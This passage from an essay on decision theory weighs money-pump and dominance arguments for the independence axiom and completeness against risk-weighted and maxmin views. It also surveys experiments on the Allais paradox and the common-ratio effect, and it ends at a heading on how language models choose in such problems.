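Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) generalises the defence. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent considers the plans that are acceptable to her now and picks any that was not worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point. He assumes that her preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it, which is weaker than transitivity, and proves that she never ends up with a plan that is worse than another available one. For naive agents, though not for sophisticated ones, the proof also requires that their plans do not affect the probabilities of events. He also proves that a sophisticated agent who uses an ordinary rule for incomplete preferences can still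 end up with a worse plan, so the protection comes from the way his rule handles past options and not from foresight alone.

John Wentworth and David Lorell defend the opposite view in *Why Not Subagents?*. Wentworth had once described an agent who would never trade an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one or the reverse, and had seen nothing wrong with her preferences. He now thinks that they lead to a dominated strategy. Suppose the agent has the mushroom pizza, and can trade it for the anchovy pizza and then trade that for the mushroom pizza plus $1. If she refuses the first trade, she misses out on a free dollar. But an agent with a gap in her preferences doesn't have to refuse every trade between the two pizzas. If she looks ahead, she will make both trades.

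Another objection is that Petersen's rule removes the gaps in the agent's preferences in practice. Once she has turned down the egg, an observer could predict her later choices as if she had a complete ranking. Petersen compares her to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay and water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but both destinations were acceptable at the outset, and it still doesn't prefer one of them. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies that this only postpones the completion of her preferences until she picks a plan. That may matter to someone who wants an agent's behaviour to stay incomplete, but it doesn't help the money-pump argument, which was meant to show that the agent loses something.

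Thornley concludes that if completeness fails, money-pump arguments have not established transitivity, independence or continuity either. This is right for the strong version of independence. But the arguments for the weak version and for Independence for Constant Prospects do not use completeness, so giving it up does not defend the Allais preferences against them. Elga and Gustafsson's argument against the Ellsberg preferences is more vulnerable to Thornley's objection, because they assume that the agent can rank the bets after the news.

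### What happens to independence without completeness

Someone who permits gaps in preferences can still accept independence. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) drops completeness from a standard set of axioms for expected utility. A set of expected utility functions then represents the agent's preferences. In the simplest theory of this kind, she prefers one prospect to another when every function in the set ranks the first higher. She satisfies the strong version of independence, because if every function ranks A above B, every function also ranks ApC above BpC.

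However, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) finds that if preferences are incomplete over a sufficiently rich range of outcomes, independence is incompatible with an axiom called Negative Dominance. Under this axiom, if you prefer one lottery to another, you must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second.

For example, suppose a collector cannot settle how much paintings are worth compared with letters. Her set contains every function that assigns a painting some value w from 0 to 1 and a letter the value 1 − w. She can have four paintings and four letters for certain, or toss a fair coin that gives her either ten paintings or ten letters. Every function assigns the mixed collection a value of 4 and the toss a value of ½ × 10w + ½ × 10(1 − w) = 5, so she prefers the toss. But she knows that she will not prefer either outcome of the toss to the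 mixed collection, because some functions in her set assign paintings a value of 0 and others assign letters a value of 0.

The paper uses such results to motivate the search for a theory that allows gaps in preferences and gives up independence. One could instead reject Negative Dominance, on the grounds that the toss is attractive for its balance of chances and not for either prize. Either way, completeness matters to independence even apart from money-pump arguments.

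### Dominance without a sequence

A defender of the sure-thing principle can also try to do without sequences, by appealing to the event-by-event dominance condition that Baccelli and Hartmann prove equivalent to Savage's P2. The strict half of this condition requires you to prefer f to g overall if f does at least as well as g in every event-by-event comparison and you would prefer f in one of them.

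This condition rules out the Allais preferences. Let f be gamble 3 and g be gamble 4, and divide the hundred tickets into 1 to 11 and 12 to 100. To compare the gambles on tickets 1 to 11 alone, let both pay $1M on the other tickets. This turns gamble 3 into gamble 1 and gamble 4 into gamble 2, and the agent prefers gamble 1. On tickets 12 to 100, gambles 3 and 4 pay the same, so she is indifferent between them there. The condition therefore requires her to prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4.

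Baccelli and Hartmann think that P2 looks most attractive as a requirement of rationality when we state it as a dominance condition. But someone who rejects P2 may find that condition less obvious than it looked. Baccelli and Hartmann distinguish this condition from a second dominance condition, equivalent to Savage's P3, which compares acts only once all the uncertainty is resolved. Maxmin satisfies the first half of the second condition, that an act is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every event. It can violate the other half, which requires a preference for the act if its outcome is also better in some event that the agent does not treat as negligible. For example, maxmin ranks Bet 2 in Ellsberg's urn no higher than no bet at all.

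In *Is risk aversion irrational?*, Stefánsson uses a similar distinction to resist the argument. State-wise dominance compares two options in each fully specified state of the world, whereas event-wise dominance lets us compare them within broader events that still contain some risk. He accepts that event-wise dominance yields the sure-thing principle if the agent can always rank her options given an event, but he denies that people who think risk aversion is rational should accept event-wise dominance.

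His example uses a draw from a hundred tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $0 | $3,500 | $0 |
| Bet B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

A cautious person might take bet B's certain $2,400 if she knew that the winning ticket was among the first 34. If she knew it was not, she would be indifferent between the bets. Event-wise dominance then requires her to prefer bet B now. But before she knows, even bet B leaves her a 66% chance of winning nothing, so she may prefer bet A, which offers a larger prize with a one-percentage-point lower chance of winning.

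Stefánsson asks why the division into tickets 1 to 34 and 35 to 100 should determine which bet she ought to prefer. If we divide the tickets more finely, bet A is better on tickets 2 to 34, so she has a reason to prefer it. In his view, state-wise dominance is compelling because a reason to prefer one option must come from some state in which it does better. This does not support event-wise dominance, since an option can be worse within each broad event, by her own ranking, and still do better in many states.

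The finer division shows that preferring bet A is not senseless, but not that the broader division is irrelevant. An agent may learn which broad event has occurred before she has to choose. If she learns that one of tickets 1 to 34 has won, she will take bet B, although beforehand she would rather have committed to bet A. This is Case 2 again, with bet B's certain $2,400 as that case's option A, bet A's risky $3,500 as its B, and winning nothing as its C. Stefánsson notes that the sequential arguments can be formulated as arguments for event-wise dominance, so a critic who finds that principle doubtful on its own still has to answer those arguments.

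## Whether a possible loss makes preferences irrational

The last step in each sequential argument is to infer that certain preferences are irrational because they lead to a dominated plan in a decision tree. This conclusion applies to everyone who has those preferences, including people who will never face such a tree. Someone could accept every calculation about the trees and still reject this inference.

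Gustafsson justifies it with the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability from *Money-Pump Arguments*: if a combination of preferences forces you to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, then a requirement of rationality rules out that combination in all possible situations.

The principle isn't limited to losses of money. The loss might matter because it is a practical danger, because it reveals an inconsistency in the agent's values, or because it shows that her preferences cannot satisfy all the requirements of rationality together. These are different arguments for the principle, and most objections to it work against only one of them.

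### A practical danger

A danger matters in proportion to its size and probability. If an agent with Allais preferences has one chance in a million of ever facing the coin-first tree, her expected loss is a ten-thousandth of a cent, and she can reasonably ignore it. Richard Pettigrew objects to money-pump arguments because an agent may think such offers unlikely. Derek Parfit objects that cyclic preferences might also have good effects.

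*Money-Pump Arguments* avoids these objections by treating the loss as a sign that something is wrong, not as a danger. The book does not claim that exploiters are common, or that people with acyclic preferences do better in life. The size of the payment does not matter either, because paying even a cent for something you could have kept for free is such a sign.

### An inconsistency in the agent's values

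Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets back $1. This is a Dutch book, and since Frank Ramsey, philosophers have used such bets to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. She seems to value a guaranteed dollar at $1.20 even if nobody ever sells her the tickets, and the bets only illustrate this.

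James Joyce discussed Dutch books in a 2017 commentary on Buchak's theory, and Buchak's reply shows what the argument assumes. Her example is Jacob, who has the risk function r(p) = p² and values every dollar equally. A bet that pays $1 with probability 0.3 is worth 0.3², or 9 cents, to him. A bet that pays $1 whenever the first does not is worth 0.7², or 49 cents. If he would also sell the bets at these prices, someone could buy both from him for 58 cents and collect $1 whatever happened.

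But Jacob would not sell the first bet for 9 cents. That would give him a 70% chance of gaining 9 cents and a 30% chance of losing 91, which he values as a loss of 42 cents. The price he would accept also depends on the bets he already holds. If he holds no other bets, he wants 51 cents for promising to pay $1 in the 30% case. If he already holds the bet that pays him $1 in that case, he wants only 9 cents, because the two payments cancel.

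Joyce's objection concerned an agent who evaluates the second bet after declining the first. Suppose the bet on the 30% case costs 10 cents and the bet on the other case costs 50. Each bet alone is worth a cent less to Jacob than it costs, but buying both guarantees a profit of 40 cents. If he judges the first by itself, he will decline it, then decline the second too and miss the profit. Buchak answers that only a myopic chooser would do this. Jacob can compare all four combinations and see that buying both is best, as the sophisticated maxmin agent did with Elga's two bets.

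So a Dutch book shows an inconsistency only if the value of two bets together must equal the sum of their separate values, and in Buchak's theory it need not. One could similarly call the Allais preferences inconsistent, because the agent values the same 11% part of a gamble differently depending on what the other 89% pays. Buchak replies that this begs the question by assuming that the parts of a gamble have fixed values. In her view they don't, because the value of a gamble depends on its overall features, such as its worst outcome and its spread.

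A loss over time can also be a misleading sign of inconsistency. As *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* points out, an argument of this kind supports the Reflection Principle, which has compelling counterexamples. Suppose you expect that after several drinks you will be overconfident about your driving. You would now sell a bet on your getting home safely for 60 cents, and later buy it back for 90. You would lose 30 cents, but you shouldn't become more confident now to prevent that. Briggs proposed a test to separate good arguments of this kind from bad ones, but the paper argues that the test's standard for coherence is too demanding. Gustafsson's trees don't depend on such a lapse, because the agent's preferences between prospects stay fixed and she only learns how a draw or a toss came out.

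### A conflict between requirements

*Money-Pump Arguments* relies on the claim that there is no "rational luck". Two people could have the same Allais preferences while only one of them ever faces the coin-first tree. That person violates Prospect Guidance whatever she does. If only she were irrational, their rationality would depend on which offers they happened to get. Gustafsson finds this implausible, so he counts both as irrational.

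A critic can agree that the two are equally rational and conclude that neither is irrational. She must then say either that rational people can face situations in which every choice is irrational, or that one of the supposed requirements of rationality isn't a requirement.

Johanna Thoma takes the second course. According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, she distinguishes two standards for judging whether an agent achieves her ends. The first requires the agent to bring about whatever prospect she most prefers at each moment. The second requires her to do well by her ranking of the prospects that were open at the start. Backward induction fits the first standard, and criticising a whole plan as worse than another fits the second. In the lock-in tree, a person with Buchak's preferences cannot meet both standards at the later node, so Thoma thinks the argument cannot use both. Gustafsson answers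 that expected utility maximisers always meet both, so we can blame the conflict on the preferences.

This answer shows only that the two standards are compatible, so each still needs its own defence. Someone could add a requirement never to refuse a bet with a positive average payoff. People who care only about their average winnings would satisfy this requirement and all the others, but that wouldn't make it irrational to be cautious about money.

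In *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, Briggs (2015) uses the conflict to argue against Buchak. Briggs adds a small bonus to free news about whether one of tickets 12 to 100 has won, which the risk-weighted agent would refuse. If the bonus adds 0.005 to every outcome, accepting is worth only 0.9951 to her, because she would take gamble 2 on learning that none of those tickets had won. She therefore refuses and takes gamble 1, which is worth 1. But she would have been better off in every state if she had accepted the bonus and still taken gamble 1.

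Buchak agrees that it is irrational to follow a plan when a better one is available, but denies that the better plan was available to this agent. Briggs replies that it was available because the agent could have made each choice in it, even if she could never have chosen the whole plan at once.

For Buchak, the answer depends on what an agent is. If an agent is a series of momentary selves, sophisticated choice makes sense, because each self can influence later selves but can't choose for them, just as she can't choose for another person. The missed bonus is then like the outcome of a game in which each player does her best given what the other will do, and both end up worse off than they could have been. Game theorists usually call this unfortunate and don't think either player is irrational. If the agent is instead the whole person over time, the better plan is available to her, and she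 should choose resolutely, which gets her the bonus. Buchak concludes that her theory is in trouble only if we combine sophisticated choice with the view that rationality applies to the person over time, and she sees no good reason to combine them.

Gustafsson answers a similar comparison by the philosopher Brian Hedden, between an agent's successive selves and the two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. He replies that the players do worse than they could have done together because they want different things, whereas an agent's successive selves have the same preferences. The later selves also know what the earlier ones chose, so they should have no trouble coordinating. This reply is weaker against someone who follows Buchak. That person's two selves rank all prospects alike, but the later one has heard the news, and they disagree about whether to take gamble 2 at that point.

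### Whether expected utility maximisers are safe

The philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out that a loss argument also needs a converse, which shows that people who satisfy the axiom can't lose in the same way. Without it, the fact that people who violate the axiom can lose gives little reason to think them irrational.

An expected utility maximiser is safe in a finite tree that she knows in advance. As in the lock-in tree, her best choice at each node is also part of her best plan, so she initially ranks the plan she follows at least as high as any other.

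An infinite series of offers, however, can lead a myopic expected utility maximiser to lose money. Suppose someone offers her a dollar, then another, and so on without end. She may stop whenever she likes and keep what she has, but if she accepts every offer, she must return all the money and pay $1 more. Because she is myopic, she accepts each dollar and ends up $1 poorer than if she had refused the first.

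A maximiser with foresight does better. *Money-Pump Arguments* shows that rationality cannot require her to accept every offer. If it did, she would foresee that accepting the first dollar would leave her $1 poorer, and she would refuse it. But she still cannot satisfy Prospect Guidance, because every plan is worse than some other. For example, stopping at $51 is better than stopping at $50. The only preference responsible for this is her preference for more money.

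Preferential Invulnerability would then make it irrational to prefer more money to less. Gustafsson therefore suggests limiting it, like Prospect Guidance, to situations with finitely many alternatives, and doubts that anyone could physically face infinitely many. The converse explains why this limit isn't arbitrary. An expected utility maximiser can comply with Prospect Guidance in a finite tree, so an agent who violates it there does so because of their preferences. In the infinite series, everyone who wants more money violates it because there are infinitely many options. A critic can still say the infinite series shows that blameless preferences may leave someone without an acceptable choice, and ask why this could never happen with four plans.

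*Money-Pump Arguments* answers differently, by counting only exploitation, and not a missed benefit, as a sign of irrationality. This protects the expected utility maximiser, but it is also why the book needs the rearranged version of the coin-first tree. A further test of this answer is a case in which someone first offers to cancel the whole series of dollars for a small payment. In a sketch of a reply, Gustafsson suggests that the agent should refuse to pay and then refuse the first dollar too, because any later stopping point would be arbitrary. The agent then leaves with nothing, although stopping at any later point would have made her richer.

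### Costs without irrationality

One can reject Preferential Invulnerability and still think that the decision trees give some reason not to violate the sure-thing principle. On this weaker view, violating the principle has disadvantages but is not irrational. The violator may have to pay to settle a choice early or turn down free information, and she may think that her way of handling risk is worth these disadvantages.

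Briggs adds a cost that arises even in single choices, which is that violators lose a way of simplifying them. In Briggs's example, someone is deciding whether to buy a frozen yogurt that may be cursed, may come with a free topping, and may have the preservative E212 in the topping. Not buying is worth 0, and buying has these utilities:

| | Topping with E212 | Topping without E212 | No topping |
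|---|---|---|---|
| Cursed | −50 | −30 | −45 |
| Not cursed | 10 | 30 | 15 |

Suppose the six cases are equally likely. An expected utility maximiser can reduce each row to its average, −41.7 if the yogurt is cursed and 18.3 if it isn't, and then consider only whether the yogurt is cursed. Briggs argues that a follower of Buchak's theory cannot do this, because how much one group of cases contributes to the value of buying also depends on the other cases.

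Buchak replies that this is only partly true. The next table shows each group's contribution to the risk-weighted value of buying, with r(p) = p². The last column shows the contributions if an uncursed yogurt without a topping is worth 5 instead of 15.

| Group of cases | Contribution | Contribution after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Cursed | −32.4 | −32.4 |
| Not cursed | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Topping | −18.9 | −19.4 |
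| No topping | −10.0 | −10.6 |

The change affects only the group in which it occurs if she divides the cases by whether the yogurt is cursed, but it affects both groups if she divides them by topping. This is because every cursed outcome is worse than every uncursed one, whereas the outcomes with and without a topping overlap. Buchak calls a group contiguous if it includes every case whose utility lies between its lowest and highest, and an agent who divides the cases into two contiguous groups can consider each by itself. Buchak suggests that this may even be an advantage, since a sensible buyer would think about the curse first.

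She concedes that her agent can use fewer simplifications, and this matters in Allais's problem. The natural way to simplify the choice between gambles 1 and 2 is to set aside tickets 12 to 100, which pay $1M under both. But in gamble 2, tickets 1 to 11 pay either nothing or $5M. The $1M paid by the other tickets falls between those amounts, so tickets 1 to 11 aren't a contiguous group. Someone with Allais preferences therefore can't ignore the tickets that pay the same under both gambles. This is inconvenient, but people accept harder decisions for the sake of other things they care about.

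### What to say about cyclic preferences

Many philosophers use the same kind of argument against cyclic preferences, so anyone who rejects it in Allais's case has to say what she thinks of cycles. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments*, you can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in your coffee and two, or between two and three, and when you can't taste a difference you prefer less sugar. But you can taste the difference between one and three, and you prefer three. So you prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. The usual argument is that someone with such preferences is exploitable and that this makes her irrational. Mongin (2012) notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that critics have disputed both steps.

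Someone who rejects Preferential Invulnerability altogether might say that your preferences are irrational for a simpler reason. If you had to choose among all three cups, you would prefer another cup to whichever one you took. But you might only ever face two cups at a time, so this argument also relies on a merely possible choice to show that your preferences are irrational. She therefore needs at least a limited version of the principle, which applies to single choices but not to series of choices.

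With that limit, she can criticise the cycle without criticising the Allais or Ellsberg preferences. Risk-weighted expected utility and maxmin both give each option a single value, so every finite set of options has a best one or a tie for best. She must also reject the rule, discussed in *Money-Pump Arguments*, that lets you take any of the three cups because none is clearly worse than the others, and she has to explain why single choices should be special. Buchak's momentary selves would provide a reason, but a defender of resolute choice can't use it, because she judges the person over time.

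Without such a limit, the defences of the Allais preferences apply to the coffee drinker too. If no momentary self makes a mistake by refusing Briggs's bonus, none makes a mistake by paying to keep a cup of coffee, and a resolute drinker can decline every trade. Buchak says we want decision theory to give a ranking of acts, which a cycle does not provide, but someone who defends cycles will deny that rational preferences have to form a ranking. It would be consistent to treat cycles, too, as costly but not irrational. But a defender of Buchak's theory or maxmin would have to give up part of her own theory to do so, since both require transitive preferences.

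## What people choose, and what they say when shown the axiom

Allais and Ellsberg both claimed that sensible people violate independence deliberately. Anyone who calls the Allais and Ellsberg preferences costly but rational relies on something like this claim. Experiments can test part of it by helping to distinguish a real preference from a slip, and by showing what people do after someone explains the axiom to them. They can't establish that a preference is rational.

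### How often the patterns appear

Many experiments use another of Allais's 1953 examples, which economists call the common-ratio effect. The best-known version, by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, is the pair of choices that Koch and colleagues explained by regret. People choose a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000. But when both chances of winning are cut to a quarter, they choose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. If A is the certain $3,000, B the 80% chance of $4,000 and C nothing, these people prefer A to B but BpC to ApC, which violates the weak version of independence.

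A person can have the Allais preferences without showing the common-ratio effect. The risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² never shows it, because dividing both chances by four divides the values of both gambles by 16 and leaves their ranking unchanged. Evidence about the common-ratio effect is therefore only indirect evidence about Allais's four gambles.

*How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) collected data from 39 articles, with 143 experimental designs and 14,909 observations. It found the common-ratio effect in 85 designs (59%), no effect in 43 and the reverse effect in 15. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports that 78% of the same designs are consistent with the effect. It seems to count every design in which more people took the safer option in the first pair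 than in the second, however small the difference.

Allais's four gambles give less regular results. In an earlier count of 81 designs, Blavatskyy and colleagues found Allais's pattern in 38, no paradox in 27 and the reverse pattern in 16. Experimenters are more likely to find the common-ratio effect if they scale the probabilities down a lot, set the middle prize close to the top one, use large hypothetical prizes, and state the probabilities directly instead of describing a lottery in stages.

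Theories that permit the patterns also predict that their appearance depends partly on the prizes. The risk-weighted agent has the Allais preferences only if $5M is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much to her as $1M, so an experimenter who used other prizes might never see her violate the axiom. But the dependence observed in experiments does not seem to fit any established theory. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, measured both effects over a wide range of prizes and probabilities and found regularities that no prominent alternative to expected utility theory explains. Those alternatives presumably include rank-dependent utility, an economic theory with essentially the same formula as Buchak's. So a defender of Buchak can't assume that people who violate independence are following her rule.

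Misunderstanding odds doesn't fully explain the pattern either. *The Persistence of Common-Ratio Effects in Multiple-Play Decisions* reports that people showed the effect less when they would play a gamble many times, but still showed it. Neither encouragement to think about the long run nor skill with numbers made a significant difference to these results.

### How random error can imitate a violation

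People sometimes answer the same question differently when asked twice, so an apparent violator may be an expected utility maximiser who made a mistake. In the common-ratio problem, such mistakes can produce more violations in one direction than in the other.

Suppose an expected utility maximiser has utilities of 0 for nothing, 0.85 for $3,000 and 1 for $4,000. She prefers the safer option in both pairs, but by only a quarter as much in the second. Now suppose that whenever she compares two options, her estimate of the difference is off by a random amount, equally likely to be anything from −0.1 to 0.1. She takes the safer option if the difference plus the error is above zero:

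| Choice | True difference | Chance that she takes the safer option |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain, or 80% of $4,000 | 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05 | 75% |
| 25% of $3,000, or 20% of $4,000 | 0.2125 − 0.20 = 0.0125 | 56.25% |

If the two errors are independent, she chooses the certain $3,000 and then the 20% chance of $4,000 with probability 0.75 × 0.4375, or about 33%. She makes the reverse pair of choices with probability 0.25 × 0.5625, or about 14%. An experiment with many people like her would produce a clear common-ratio effect, although none of them has a preference that violates independence.

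McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking for valuations. With the prizes above, a participant would say what sum, received for certain, is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and then what sum, received with a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Expected utility theory requires the two sums to be the same. They found no evidence of a systematic common-ratio preference among 900 online participants. They then gave the same people ordinary choices and showed how noise could generate the common-ratio effect even in people without the preference.

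Echenique and Tserenjigmid defend the older evidence. They object that a calculation like the one above assumes the error stays the same size when the chances shrink. If the person varies in how much she wants $3,000 or $4,000, then dividing the chances by four also divides the variation by four, and she takes the safer option equally often in both pairs. They think this is a better model of a noisy expected utility maximiser, because her preferences satisfy independence at every moment. They also show that noise can distort valuations. For a risk-averse person, an upward error in utility changes the sum she names by more than an equal downward error, so the average valuations can differ even if she maximises expected utility.

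The way an experimenter asks a question may also affect the answers, independently of noise. In *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, the most common choices followed Allais's pattern, but the most common happiness ratings for the same options were consistently risk-averse.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose a stricter test that uses choices. Roughly, an effect counts only if most people take the safer option in the first pair and most take the riskier one in the second. The noisy maximiser in the table fails this test because she takes the safer option more than half the time in both pairs. By this test, 41% of the 143 designs show the common-ratio effect and 7% show the reverse.

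In the choices that McGranaghan and colleagues collected, both figures are 10%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid think the prizes and odds used may help explain this. They simulated someone whose preferences violate expected utility theory and found that only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and odds would reveal the violation.

Even the stricter test can mislead when people differ. Suppose two thirds of a group prefer the safer option in both pairs, but they always choose it in the first pair and choose at random in the second. Everyone else always takes the riskier option. Then 67% take the safer option in the first pair and 33% in the second, but nobody's preferences violate independence. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that if we allow errors of this kind, hardly any result could count against expected utility theory. They simulated 10,000 experiments on a noisy agent who violates the theory.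 The permissive standard detected the violation in 3 of them, and their own test in 9,727.

Error is a less natural explanation for Allais's four gambles. For an expected utility maximiser, the difference in expected utility between gambles 1 and 2 is 0.11·u(1M) − 0.10·u(5M) − 0.01·u(0), the same as between gambles 3 and 4. Errors of a constant size would therefore produce as many violations in one direction as in the other. Error alone could produce Allais's pattern only if people erred differently in the two pairs, perhaps because a choice is easier to judge when one option is certain.

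### Raising the stakes

Some economists expect people to follow expected utility theory more closely when enough money is at stake. Allais expected the opposite, which is why he chose enormous prizes. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) tested these predictions in *How Real is Hypothetical?* with 955 university students in Kenya. They kept Allais's probabilities but set the smaller prize at either 100 or 10,000 Kenyan shillings, and made the larger prize five times as large. The top prize of 50,000 shillings was worth about $400, which they estimated was four to five months' income for a typical participant.

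Participants who played for real money faced only one of the two pairs, so that neither choice could affect the other. Those who played for imaginary money faced both.

| Stakes | Chose gamble 1 over 2 | Chose gamble 3 over 4 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, low | 14.8% | 5.1% | 9.8 |
| Real, high | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24.1 |
| Imaginary, low | 27.5% | 10.6% | 16.9 |
| Imaginary, high | 47.8% | 17.0% | 30.8 |

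Small discrepancies in the gaps are due to rounding. An expected utility maximiser who makes no errors takes the safer gamble in both pairs or in neither, so a group of them would show no gap. With real money, the gap more than doubled when the stakes rose. Participants also took longer over the high-stakes choice, with a median of 137 seconds compared with 118 at low stakes, so haste does not seem to explain the violations.

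Among participants with high imaginary stakes, the violations were lopsided, with 38.4% choosing gambles 1 and 4 and only 7.5% choosing gambles 2 and 3. Errors of a constant size would have made the two groups about equal.

Gneezy and colleagues also argue that random errors would make the increase look smaller than it is. Such errors pull choices towards an even split, and people should make fewer of them when more is at stake. At high real stakes, a majority took gamble 1 and a minority took gamble 3, as the stricter test requires. If everyone erred equally often, and less than half the time, errors could not turn a majority into a minority. However, only 159 people made the first of these choices, and the 56% who took gamble 1 is not reliably more than half in a group that small.

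### Describing a gamble in stages

Suppose someone shows the common-ratio effect, and now has to survive a draw with a 25% chance before she can win anything. We can ask her to choose in four situations:

1. She sees only the overall odds, a 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000.
2. She hears about the draw and commits herself before it takes place.
3. She chooses after surviving the draw.
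4. There is no draw, and she simply chooses between a certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000.

She takes the chance of $4,000 in situation 1 and the certain $3,000 in situation 4, so her choice must change somewhere in between. If it changes between 1 and 2, she treats a two-stage lottery differently from a one-stage lottery with the same odds. If it changes between 2 and 3, she doesn't want to carry out her plan, and may pay to commit herself to it. If it changes between 3 and 4, the risk she has survived affects her choice, as it does for Machina's agent.

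The evidence suggests that many people change their choices between 1 and 2. Blavatskyy and colleagues found that the common-ratio effect is less likely when experimenters describe the options as compound lotteries or in terms of frequencies. In a 2021 study, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball had people choose between simple lotteries and between compound ones, then showed them both versions together. On average, people revised their choices towards what independence requires.

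Someone whose preference changes only at this step may avoid the conflict in Gustafsson's one-choice tree, because she plans to take the $3,000 and still wants it after the draw. But then her preferences depend on whether the same odds are stated in one step or two. This is a weak basis for a counterexample to independence, unless she has a reason to care about the stages.

### Showing people the axiom

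If people gave up the patterns once they understood the axiom, it would be harder to call the patterns considered choices. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, describe earlier experiments that point in opposite directions. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked whether people accept Savage's sure-thing principle, using 29 subjects and imaginary choices. Humphrey and Kruse (2024, 2025) returned to the question with modern methods. They showed participants statements that challenged their choices, then let them revise those choices. Many kept their choices and regarded them as reasonable, confirming Slovic and Tversky's finding.

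Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) found the opposite. They first explained several axioms in abstract terms and asked participants whether they wanted to follow them. Between 82% and 90% endorsed each of the standard axioms. The participants then chose between lotteries, and those who had broken an axiom they endorsed could revise either their choices or their endorsement. Nearly four times as many changed their choices to fit the axiom as withdrew their endorsement.

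Critics think Nielsen and Rehbeck's presentation of the axioms contributed to this result. The researchers mixed the standard axioms with meaningless rules and with rules that prescribed the opposite, which may have made the standard ones look better. They called the axioms "decision rules" and told participants that their choices were inconsistent with them, but didn't mention any reason someone might want to break one. They also offered revisions only to people who had endorsed the axiom, which left out those most likely to reject it on reflection.

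Herweg and colleagues changed these features in an experiment with 349 people at the University of Bonn. They called the axioms "choice assistants" and asked participants whether they would let each one make a choice for them. Participants then made 20 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to €60. Finally, they saw which choices each axiom implied and could revise all their decisions. One randomly selected decision determined the payment.

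In the main comparison, 237 participants saw what both lotteries would pay on each number from 1 to 100. Herweg and colleagues called a violation intentional if the person still broke the axiom after revising and did not endorse it in the end. They called it a mistake if she ended up both endorsing the axiom and obeying it. The last column leaves out violations that fit neither description:

| Axiom | Endorsed at first | Broke it at least once | Intentional share of clear violations |
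|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 82.7% | 52.3% | 45.3% |
| Transitivity | 68.4% | 28.3% | 73.2% |
| Consistency (the same odds get the same treatment) | 54.4% | 39.7% | 75.0% |
| Branch independence | 39.7% | 40.1% | 90.6% |

Of the four axioms, branch independence matters most for Allais, since it is essentially Independence for Constant Prospects applied to a shared payoff. It was also the least popular. About a quarter of participants broke it intentionally, and under 3% by mistake. If we count only people who had endorsed it at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, the share of violations that were intentional falls from 90.6% to 62.5%. So the experiments' results differ partly because of whose violations were counted.

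However, the label "intentional" is too generous. Another 112 participants saw only a list of each lottery's prizes and odds. In that format, the two questions in each consistency test were identical, so a person could break the axiom only by answering the same question differently. More than a quarter of these participants did so, and 71% of the clear violations still counted as intentional. Some of these people were probably indifferent between the lotteries, but few can have had a considered objection to giving the same answer twice. Someone who declines the choice assistant and then leaves her answers unchanged counts as an intentional violator whether or not she has thought about the axiom. Herweg and colleagues consider whether fatigue explains their result, and point out that 29% of the intentional violations involved a change of mind about the axiom, compared with 3% of the mistakes.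 So some people did reconsider, but most intentional violators had never endorsed the axiom and did not change their minds.

The results for stochastic dominance also make it hard to treat persistence as a sign of rationality. In one problem, both lotteries gave a 20% chance of €30, but one gave a 42% chance of €9 and the other a 38% chance. Both paid nothing otherwise. The better lottery paid nothing on the numbers where the worse one paid €30, so a person who feared regret might choose the worse one. When participants saw only the odds, nobody violated dominance. When they saw the payoffs for each number, more than half did at least once, and almost half of the clear violations counted as intentional.

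Buchak accepts stochastic dominance, and Gustafsson's argument against the Allais preferences uses a weaker form of it. If standing by a choice were enough to make it rational, these participants would refute stochastic dominance as well as independence. So if a defender of the Allais preferences appeals to people's persistence, she has to explain why that persistence counts against independence but not against stochastic dominance. She could say that people have better reasons for violating independence, but then those reasons support her case, and the number of people who persist adds little.

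All four axioms in the Bonn experiment concern lotteries with stated odds, so we can't infer from it whether people would stand by the Ellsberg preferences. None of these revision experiments, as Herweg and colleagues describe them, showed participants a sequential dominance argument. Participants learned that their choices broke an axiom, but not that the same preferences could lead them to pay a dollar for odds they could have had for free. An experimenter could show the coin-first tree to people who had just refused to revise their choices of gambles 1 and 4. If many then changed their minds, that would suggest they find the argument's premises more convincing than the axiom.

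## How language models choose in these problems and under rewording

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and nobody gives it a utility function. Its answer to a question about Allais's gambles depends on its training, which probably included many textbook discussions of them. Here, a model "prefers" an option only in the sense that it tends to choose it. Researchers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times and vary the wording, each time with no memory of earlier answers, which they can't do with people.

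### GPT-4 on Allais and Ellsberg

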